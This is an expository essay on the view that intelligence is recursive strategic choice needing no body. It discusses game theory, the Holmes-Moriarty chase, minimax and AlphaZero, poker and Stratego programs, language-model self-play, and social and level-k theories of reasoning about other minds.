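# Intelligence as Recursive Strategy Without a Body: The Case For and Against

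## The claim and the ideas it rests on

On one view, intelligence is the ability to choose well among others who are also choosing. An agent with this ability predicts what the others will do, knowing that they are predicting what it will do, and acts on that prediction. This description includes no hands, eyes or brain, which suggests that a theory of intelligence could leave out the body. The view draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, and on artificial intelligence, where programmers have built machines that plan by predicting what an opponent will do. Its critics include philosophers and scientists who think that a mind needs a body, and others who think it needs only some contact with a world.

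The view combines three claims:

1. Intelligence is strategic: at bottom it consists in choosing well where the result also depends on what others choose.
2. Its working is recursive: the agent reasons about others who are reasoning about it.
3. A full description of it need not mention a body.

Any of these ideas could be true without the others. A mathematician who proves a theorem alone shows intelligence without an opponent, so someone could agree that intelligence needs no body and still deny that it is strategic. A poker player might bluff at the right rate out of habit, which is good strategy without reasoning about reasoning. And someone could hold that intelligence is strategic and recursive, but that only creatures with bodies achieve it.

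The claims also come from different authors, most of whom were writing about something narrower than intelligence. In a foreword quoted by Mises Wire, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, wrote that atoms and stars may collide but, unlike people, "do not fight each other", so the methods of physics might not suit social problems. This contrast gives strategy a subject of its own but leaves open whether intelligence is only strategy. The recursive part appears in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026), a study of language models in group decisions. It treats reasoning about others' beliefs as a requirement of strategic interaction, because the best action depends on what one expects others to do. Minimax search (choosing the move with the best outcome if the opponent makes their best reply) and level-k models (in which players reason only a few steps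 about each other) give that idea exact forms. The idea of doing without a body appears in *Nature's Insight* (2025), a survey of reasoning in AI agents, which lists strategic reasoning among the uses of "disembodied AI". The survey uses that term to classify software and does not offer it as a theory of mind.

### Choosing alone and choosing among others

Decision theory deals with one agent facing an uncertain world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. By watching for a while, the traveller can estimate the danger, say 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras. If the safe bridge is a day's hard walk upstream, the traveller has to decide whether the walk is worth it. That may take some thought, but the risks stay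 the same whichever bridge the traveller chooses.

The standard rule for such problems is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the traveller rates death at 0, a quick safe crossing at 1, and a safe crossing after the long walk at 0.95. The rocky bridge then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is less than 0.95, so the traveller should take the long walk.

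The ratings come from the agent's own preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam is rated 0 and Cardiff 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so stretching or shifting the whole scale changes no choice. But the preferences have to be orderly. Someone who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, but strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, would swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, then pay to get back to Amsterdam, ending up where they started but with less money.

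The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for expected utility: infinite values, goods that can't be compared, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. Any account of intelligence that uses expected utility to measure how well an agent chooses faces the same problems.

Game theory applies when an agent deals with others who can anticipate what it will do. Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory* retells an Indian story in which monkeys carry a hat seller's hats up a tree. He throws down his own hat, the monkeys imitate him, and he collects them all. Decades later his grandson tries the same trick under the same tree. This time a monkey climbs down, takes the hat, slaps him and asks whether he thinks he is the only one with a grandfather. The grandfather had treated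 the monkeys like falling rocks, as things with a known pattern of behaviour. The grandson did the same, but his trick failed because the monkeys had predicted what he would do.

Strategic recursion is choosing by working out what others will choose, when their choices depend on working out one's own. In game theory, which analyses such choices, a strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every situation it may face. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, measured in utility, given what it believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. According to the archived encyclopedia article *Game theory*, the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium,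 provided players may choose at random.

Not everyone agrees that decisions involving a second player need a separate theory. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player in a finite game where all moves are visible should treat it as a one-player decision problem. The player assigns a probability to every later choice in the game, including the opponent's, and works backwards from the end. The opponent is then one more uncertain thing to forecast. If Rosenthal is right, even about only this class of games, the claim that intelligence is strategic is somewhat weaker, because part of what looks like a special skill would be ordinary decision-making about something unusually hard to forecast.

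### Holmes and Moriarty

The standard illustration of the regress comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform and assumes that Moriarty will hire a faster special train. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Each man must pick a station without knowing the other's choice, and if they pick the same one, Holmes dies.

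Morgenstern wrote about Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes in 1928 and again in 1935. He thought it showed that perfect foresight, an assumption then common in economics, contradicts itself. Holmes would like to take the train to Dover, but Moriarty can guess that and go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can guess that as well, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning starts again. "This chain can never be broken by an act of knowledge", Morgenstern wrote in a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017); only "an arbitrary act" could end it.

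According to Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, the mathematician Eduard Čech then pointed Morgenstern to a paper from 1928, in which John von Neumann had already proved that each side in a finite two-player game of pure conflict has an optimal strategy, often a random one. The two men met at Princeton, and in 1944 they published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which returns to the chase and gives it numbers. These are the payoffs to Moriarty, as Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, sets them out:

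| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 (Holmes dies) | 0 (Holmes is alive, but still in England) |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 (Holmes reaches the Continent) | 100 (Holmes dies) |

Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, since whatever one man gains, the other loses. No box in the table is an equilibrium, because in each box one of the men would do better at the other station.

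What ends the regress is a mixed strategy, which picks a move at random with fixed odds. Let *p* be the probability that Holmes goes on to Dover. If Moriarty goes to Dover, he can expect 100*p*. If he stops at Canterbury, he can expect −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which comes to 100 − 150*p*. Holmes wants to keep the larger of these two as small as he can. One rises with *p* and the other falls, so the best he can do is to make them equal:

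100*p* = 100 − 150*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4.

Holmes should go to Dover with a probability of 40% and get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. The same method gives Moriarty's odds. If he goes to Dover with probability *q*, his expected payoff is 150*q* − 50 when Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100*q* when Holmes gets off early. These are equal at *q* = 0.6, so Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%. The book gives the same probabilities for both men, in a sentence reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018).

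Even if Moriarty retraces every step of Holmes's reasoning, he learns only that Holmes will go to Dover four times in ten. At those odds both stations are worth exactly 40 to Moriarty, so he has no reason to prefer either, and Holmes has nothing further to react to. Morgenstern was right that an arbitrary act must break the chain, but in 1935 he did not yet know that the best odds for that act could be calculated.

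Holmes dies if he and Moriarty pick the same station. Both go to Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and both stop at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so his chance of death is 48%. He reaches the Continent 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The other 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), he is alive at Canterbury while Moriarty rushes past, as happens in Doyle's story.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria Station. Carter objects that this confuses a forecast with an outcome, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead and would do well to insist on playing the game out. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it does not affect the arithmetic. The 48% depends on what Moriarty does. Holmes's mixed strategy guarantees him an expected payoff of −40 whatever Moriarty chooses, but his chance of death is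 40% if Moriarty always goes to Dover and 60% if Moriarty always stops at Canterbury. The figure also depends on the payoffs. If Moriarty did not mind where Holmes escaped to, so that the −50 became 0, both men should toss a fair coin, and Holmes would die half the time.

Sakai doubts the solution, finding it hard to imagine Moriarty drawing lots during a chase that will happen only once. That may be so, but being predictable is fatal in a single chase, and the calculation doesn't assume a repeat. Sakai's doubt is a stronger objection to mixed strategies as a description of what people do. If people can't use mixed strategies, the paradox returns. David Glasner, the economist who writes Uneasy Money, notes that a single chase then has no equilibrium, so no pair of forecasts could both be correct.

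The solution contains little recursion, which may be its most awkward feature for the claim about intelligence. The problem is recursive, but the answer came from two short equations that can be solved without ever thinking "he thinks that I think." A player could reach the right odds by algebra, or by copying someone who had. So solving a strategic problem that contains a regress does not show that the solver is reasoning recursively.

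### What "independent of a body" can mean

The claim about the body is the vaguest part of the view. Someone who calls intelligence independent of embodiment could mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't help establish the others.

The words "without a body" could mean that the hardware does not matter. Moriarty's 60/40 strategy is the same whether he works it out in his head, on paper or with a computer. Game theory encourages this way of thinking. *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory* (2017), a critical essay, says the theorist can view players as "identical computers running the same software". This is a modest claim, because the hardware could vary and still always have to be inside a body of some sort.

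The claim could also mean that intelligence needs no physical body, meaning one with limbs and sense organs. Two definitions of an agent in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy don't mention a body. Its entry on game theory defines an agent as "an entity with preferences", and its entry on decision theory defines one as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. These definitions don't settle the question, because a theory can leave out something its subject needs, as books on chess openings leave out the players' need for food. A share-trading program is better evidence, because it makes strategic choices without limbs. But it still interacts with the world by receiving prices and sending orders.

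A bolder version of the claim says that intelligence doesn't need sensory contact with the world either. Once Holmes has the table of payoffs in his head, he can close his eyes and solve the equations. But he knew he was in a game because he had seen Moriarty on the platform. Defenders of this version have to decide whether sensory contact is unnecessary only during the reasoning, or was unnecessary all along, including when the reasoner learned what "Dover" and "dead" refer to. The second option raises the problem of grounding, which is how symbols get their meaning from things outside the symbols.

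The most extreme meaning is independence from any environment, where the environment is everything, physical or digital, that receives an agent's actions and returns its observations and payoffs. This meaning is the hardest to defend because it conflicts with the view's own first claim, that intelligence is strategic. Strategy needs a game, and a game always includes at least another player and some arrangement that turns both players' moves into results. Holmes, for example, could not be strategic without Moriarty, the railway and the two stations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most important part of the environment for an agent in such a situation is the other players' expectations and likely reactions.

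A defender could answer that a mind might play against itself, imagining both the opponent and the rules. But these would then serve as the environment, since they would take in the player's moves and return results. They would be separate from the player even though they were in the same head or computer.

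## Recursive game search as a formula for intelligence

A chess program chooses its move by playing against a simulated opponent, under rules its programmer supplied. In *A Formula for Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) took this method as a model for intelligence more widely. His rule for chess is to "select your best move on the assumption that your opponent will do the same". He argued that if this one sentence is enough for excellent chess, then either it is a formula for at least some forms of intelligence or chess is not an intelligent game. He favoured the first answer, and said the method had already worked on problems in mathematics, finance and business.

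### Pick Best Move

Kurzweil turned the rule into a program called Pick Best Move. It is recursive in the programmer's sense, which means that one of its steps is to run itself:

1. List every move that the rules allow.
2. For each move, set up the board as it would stand afterwards.
3. If the game is over on that board, record the win, loss or draw.
4. If not, run Pick Best Move on that board from the opponent's side to find the reply. That run starts another for one's own next move, and so on.
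5. Once every line has reached the end of a game, pass the results back up and choose the move with the best one.

This procedure plays perfect chess, because draws by repetition keep any line from going on forever. For a different game, the programmer replaces only the part that lists the legal moves. The program can run on anything from a pocket computer to a supercomputer, so the formula needs no body, at least in the modest sense that the hardware doesn't matter.

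This is minimax search, which can be written as a formula. The value *V*(*s*) of a position *s*, to the player who is planning, is:

- the payoff at *s*, if the game is over;
- the largest *V* among the positions one move away, if it is the planner's turn;
- the smallest *V* among those positions, if it is the opponent's turn.

The definition of *V* contains *V*, but always for a position one move later, so the calculation always stops in a finite game. Holmes and Moriarty's reasoning had no such stopping point because, unlike chess players, they could not see each other's moves before responding.

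Suppose the planner can play A or B. The opponent can answer A in two ways, which leave the planner with 3 or 5, and can answer B in two ways, which leave 9 or −2. A hopeful player would try B for the 9. The recursive player expects the opponent to answer A with the 3 and B with the −2:

*V* = max(min(3, 5), min(9, −2)) = max(3, −2) = 3.

So the recursive player picks A, and no opponent can hold it below 3.

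Minimax involves reasoning about an opponent's reasoning, but it needs no knowledge of the actual opponent. The program treats every opponent as a copy of itself, so in exchange for the guarantee it can miss a better move against a weaker player. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent picks the wrong reply. Then A is worth 3 + 2*p* on average and B is worth 11*p* − 2, so a player who knew that *p* was above 5/9, or about 56%, should play B. To choose B for this reason, the program would have to take an average, as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does when it plans, instead of the smallest value.

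### The cost of looking ahead

The method is much older than Kurzweil's essay. The paper that Čech recommended to Morgenstern was von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), from 1928. Its minimax theorem is that the most one player can guarantee in a game like the chase to Dover equals the least the other can hold them to, and both are 40 in the chase.

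Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, applied the principle to computers. He saw that a perfect player must exist in theory but that nobody could build one. Hsu (2013), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess by C.E. Shannon*, reports Shannon's estimate that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions. Kurzweil calculated that a perfect program would need about 40 billion years to make its first move.

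Both men had the same remedy. The program stops after a fixed number of moves, the cut-off depth, and estimates how good the position is. The rule that makes this estimate is the evaluation function, *f*. With *d* moves left to look ahead, the recursion becomes:

- *V*(*s*, 0) = *f*(*s*);
- *V*(*s*, *d*) is the largest or smallest *V*(*s′*, *d* − 1) among the positions *s′* one move away, depending on whose turn it is.

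Finished games still receive their actual payoff. Kurzweil thought it was enough for the evaluation function to add up the values of the pieces, with ten points for a queen, five for a rook and so on.

By his figure, each extra move the program looks ahead multiplies the computation by about eight. Looking four moves further ahead therefore takes 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 times as much computation, and looking eight moves further takes almost 17 million times as much.

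Without shortcuts the factor would be about 30. Alpha-beta pruning probably explains most of the difference. In the example above, a program that has found A to be worth 3, and then finds the reply to B that leaves −2, can drop B without looking at the 9, because the opponent would hold B to −2 or less. This pruning never changes the chosen move, and at best it cuts the factor to about the square root of the number of legal moves.

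Shannon also described a riskier way to reduce computation. While his "Type A" program searches every line to the same depth, his "Type B" program searches only the promising lines, so it needs a way to identify them before searching them.

### Where recursion needs judgement

Kurzweil didn't think that recursion could do everything. He sorted problems into three classes:

- Some are small enough to analyse completely, such as noughts and crosses.
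- Some are too large for that, but recursion with a cut-off and a simple evaluation still matches most people. He put chess here.
- Some defeat every simple evaluation, so a player who stops searching needs a deep judgement of the position. He put the board game Go here, along with parts of mathematics and many practical problems.

He wrote that in Go, meaningful progress takes so many moves that a program using recursion alone plays badly. He suggested that neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples, might supply the missing judgement. He also conceded that even in chess, people make little use of recursion and rely on patterns they have learned. This weakens his case considerably, because if good human players work mainly by recognition, then recursion is only one way to produce intelligent play and people mostly use another.

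His forecast for chess was accurate. In 1992 the best programs were rated about 2600 on the Elo scale, which scores players by their results against one another, and the world champion was rated 2800. Programs were gaining 45 points a year, which would close the gap in about four and a half years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Deep Blue needed more than a count of pieces, however. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of its kind evaluated positions using features handcrafted by grandmasters, such as king safety and pawn structure in Stockfish. Computer chess, too, therefore depended on human judgement.

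DeepMind then found a way for programs to learn judgement by playing against themselves, a method called self-play. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go this way. Silver and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. How often it tried each first move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*, usually better than the network's own. The program plays both sides to the end, records the real result, *z*, and adjusts the network to reduce

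(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*,

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. The first part pulls the estimate towards what really happened. The second pulls the network's preferences towards the choices that the search reached. A better network then guides the next searches, which give it better choices to learn from.

In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was much closer to Shannon's Type B. AlphaZero is the best evidence for Kurzweil's formula, because recursive play gave it the judgement that he thought recursion lacked, even though it had no human games to copy.

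AlphaZero's judgement is narrow, though. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### Hidden information

A poker program can't work out the best bet for one hand by looking ahead from that hand alone. The value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it, and so on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. Chess avoids this problem because the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it.

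*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains how successful poker programs dealt with hidden information. DeepStack (2017), Libratus (2018) and Pluribus (2019) recast the game in terms of what everyone at the table can see, then reasoned about all the hands each player might hold. The computation this requires grows with the amount of hidden information. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the identities of its 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

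Their own program for Stratego, Ataraxos, uses one trained network to choose moves and another to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game it samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

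Such programs vary considerably in how they mix search and learning. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, which is superhuman at a form of chess in which much of the opponent's side is invisible. Obscuro relies wholly on search during the game and borrows its evaluation function from Stockfish. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) relied on learning, training a network to play an online strategy game through seven days of plain self-play, with only wins and losses as its signal. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

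### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a neural network that plays chess well without looking ahead, which it shouldn't be able to do if recursion is how intelligence works. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained the network on the resulting 15 billion estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the highest-rated one. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Very few of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised most of the answers.

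Search still helps. These are Elo ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, where Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design:

| Program | Best network without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | – | 2711 |

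The gap of 440 points for Leela means that the version with search would score about 93% against the version without.

The network also relied heavily on Stockfish's search. Its training labels took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time, so much of the looking ahead happened before the game instead of during it. The network had trouble finishing games it had almost won, because it rated several winning moves equally and could switch between plans. In such positions the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves, so the bot still used some search during play.

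A network may even look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network with its search turned off, on hard puzzles that it solves. A simple decoder used the network's internal activity to predict, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. When the researchers replaced the activity for that later move's destination square with activity from a slightly different board, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from, say, 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network handles positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

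So strong chess without search is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. But the network's look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counter its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's network seems to combine short look-ahead with learned habits that sometimes override it.

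### Whether skill at games carries over

A formula for intelligence should help a program with tasks outside the game in which it learned the formula. Researchers have tested this on language models, which can both play games and answer questions.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game, and rewarded it only for winning. They then tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games instead raised its average only to 39.7%.

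The choice of opponent also affected the results. Training collapsed when the model played against random moves. Against a fixed opponent, the model learned to win 62.5% of its games but gained less on the questions, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. This doesn't work against an opponent that improves at the same rate, which is some support for the idea that strategic pressure builds general ability.

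However, the gains were smaller in models with more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason step by step improved by 1.4. The games probably drew out a habit of careful reasoning that the first model had already picked up from text, since noughts and crosses can hardly have taught it competition mathematics. The better-trained models probably had less of that habit left to gain.

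Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative card game, Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Their model improved by up to 28.7% on games that it hadn't practised. On question sets, the effect depended on whether it worked alone:

| Setting | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74 | 62.79 |
| In a debate between models | 72.45 | 75.96 |
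| In a cooperating team of models | 79.14 | 82.15 |

The model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.39% to 34.85% when it worked alone, but rose from 37.88% to 45.45% in debate. The largest headline gain was ten points on a mathematics competition, which is three more correct answers out of 30. Practice at strategy seems to carry over modestly to other tasks, and somewhat more to those that involve other agents.

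### An intelligence score from chess moves

Mehmet Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, a game theorist at King's College London, went further and proposed a way to measure intelligence from play. For each move, a chess engine estimates how many points the player could expect after the best available move and after the move they made. The difference is the expected loss. Adding these losses over a game gives the game point loss, and the raw score is

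raw score = result − game point loss,

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For ordinary players, Ismail also reduces the score when the opponent is weak. He then rescales it so that the average player has 100 and the standard deviation is 15, as in an IQ test:

Game Intelligence = 157.57 + 18.55 × raw score.

A grandmaster who draws after giving away 0.4 points has a raw score of 0.1 and a Game Intelligence of about 159.

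Ismail applied the measure to more than a billion moves. Magnus Carlsen has the highest average in world championship games, at 161. When elite tournaments are included, Carlsen, Kasparov and Bobby Fischer share the top score of 157. Stockfish averages 172, but that figure isn't strictly comparable with the human ones because, in games between machines, each engine's losses come from its opponent's estimates.

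Because the measure includes the result, it captures more than a count of errors. Fischer gave away 0.75 points a game and Carlsen 0.66, yet they have the same score. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves led opponents into more mistakes. Minimax doesn't account for this skill, because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply.

The score doesn't by itself measure intelligence in general. Ismail warns that the outcome of a single game can't capture intelligence, and that luck can decide games such as backgammon. Averaging over thousands of chess games removes much of the luck but still measures only chess. The scores resemble IQs because they are scaled using 100 and 15, and darts scores could be scaled the same way. IQ tests draw on several kinds of reasoning, typically verbal, mathematical and spatial, but Ismail's data don't cover how the same players do at anything other than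 chess. Without that comparison, a score of 161 is evidence of extraordinary chess ability, and Stockfish can score higher without being able to play any other game.

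## Intelligence as reasoning about other reasoners

A minimax program can play well without any information about its opponent, but another version of the claim makes such information central. On this view, other thinkers are the hardest part of a thinker's surroundings, so intelligence is mainly the ability to model minds that are modelling one's own.

*Laying The Foundation for a Theory of Stacked Language Games*, an online essay by The Inexact Sciences, argues that intelligence is "fundamentally strategic" because it is a model of the environment, and much of the human environment consists of other people. The essay describes intelligence as learning about one's surroundings and using that knowledge to steer towards a preferred future. Plants and climates are fairly static, but rivals and employers are steering too, based on what they expect the thinker to do.

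This argument skips a step. If intelligence models whatever surrounds it, then it is strategic only to the extent that its surroundings include other reasoners. The argument needs evidence that other minds made high intelligence necessary, or that nothing else requires as much intelligence.

### Crusoe and Friday

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey started from a puzzle about apes, which solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories but seem to have little use for this ability in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful and predators were few. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying. Humphrey knew of no case in the wild where a chimpanzee had used its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem.

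Humphrey's answer was that apes need their intelligence to deal with each other. Robinson Crusoe faced many practical difficulties on his desert island, but in Humphrey's reading, life there became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. Each member of a group gains by keeping the group together and also by outmanoeuvring the others. To do both, it has to predict how they will respond to its behaviour, using evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to looking ahead in chess, which Kurzweil would propose as a formula for intelligence sixteen years later. But Humphrey thought the comparison left out sympathy, since social animals partly adopt each other's goals, while chess players only want to win.

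Humphrey also proposed a mechanism that would keep raising intelligence. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so any inherited advantage in outwitting them spreads. Later generations therefore face cleverer rivals, whereas a termite mound gets no harder to raid as chimpanzees get cleverer. He called this process a ratchet and expected it to stop when social disputes took up too much of the time animals needed for finding food.

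In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a book on the competitive side of this idea. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) summarises the skills involved as manipulating others, avoiding manipulation, and forming alliances to outcompete rivals.

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis turned the idea into something biologists could measure. It holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with complex social lives. Dunbar compared the typical group size of each kind of primate with its neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (a region involved in memory and learning) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. According to DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017), the ratio rose with group size but showed no relationship with the share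 of fruit in the diet.

### Reasoning in levels

Humphrey's comparison with chess leaves open how many steps ahead a social animal has to think. Level-k models make the number of steps explicit:

- A level-0 player doesn't reason about others. The modeller decides what it does, such as choosing at random.
- A level-*k* player, for *k* of 1 or more, plays a best response to the belief that everyone else is at level *k* − 1.

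Suppose a level-0 Holmes stays on his train to the end of the line. A level-1 Moriarty then goes to Dover, so a level-2 Holmes gets off at Canterbury. A level-3 Moriarty would stop at Canterbury, and a level-4 Holmes would stay on to Dover. The regress that troubled Morgenstern ends at whatever level a player stops thinking. The drawback is that each man believes he has thought exactly one step further than his opponent, which can't be true of both.

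The best-known example is a game called "guess two-thirds of the average". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. With enough players that one guess hardly moves the average, the higher levels choose as follows:

| Level | Average it expects | Its guess |
|---|---|---|
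| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| *k* | 50 × (2/3)^(*k* − 1) | 50 × (2/3)^*k* |

The guesses fall below 1 at level 10 and approach 0 without reaching it. Zero is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. If everyone chose the same number above 0, the target would be lower than that number, so a player could win by choosing a lower one.

Players can also reach 0 by ruling out the highest numbers first. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher. If everyone knows that, the target can't exceed 44.4, then 29.6, and so on. Each step requires more confidence in the other players, first that they are rational, then that they know the rest are rational, and so on.

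In practice people usually stop after a few steps, so a player who chooses 0 will probably lose. The psychologist Jun Zhang explains in *Reflexive Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Games* (2014) that someone might follow the reasoning all the way to 0 and still guess 24 or 35, because they expect others to stop early. A middling guess can therefore come from a shallow thinker or from a deep thinker with a realistic view of the other players.

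Level-k models have no room for that second kind of player, who expects a mixture of opponents. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong set out in 2004, allows for it. In their model a level-*k* player believes that others are spread over all the levels below its own, in the right proportions. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of players at level *h*, then a level-*k* player believes the share is

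*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)] for *h* below *k*, and 0 for all other levels.

Suppose 20% of players are at level 0, 30% at level 1 and the rest higher. A level-2 player overlooks the rest, so it thinks 40% of its opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. In the level-k model, it would guess 22.2. It is still overconfident, because it assumes no opponent is as sophisticated as it is.

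### Beliefs about another player's beliefs

Players in these models start with a fixed view of how deeply others think, but interactive decision models let players learn this as they go. In an ordinary planning model, an agent assigns probabilities to things it can't see, such as hidden cards, and revises them as evidence comes in. In an interactive model, the hidden things include the other player's aims, beliefs and way of planning. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so the agent's model of the other player can include that player's model of the agent.

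To choose a move, the agent works through the planning problem it imagines the other player faces, predicts that player's move, and plans its own around the prediction. It then observes what the other player does and updates its beliefs. Modellers usually nest beliefs only to a fixed depth, because it is hard to determine whether endlessly nested beliefs can be made consistent.

*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) presents a model of this kind. Each player acts on what it thinks the other values, what it thinks the other thinks it values, and so on. Once the recursion has a limit, the best move depends on how many steps of this reasoning the opponent takes, so a player has to estimate that number from the opponent's behaviour. The paper compares models with and without such estimates on choices from a "stag hunt", a game in which two hunters can catch large prey only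 together. It shows that choices in such games can reveal whether players are making inferences about each other, and how sophisticated those inferences are.

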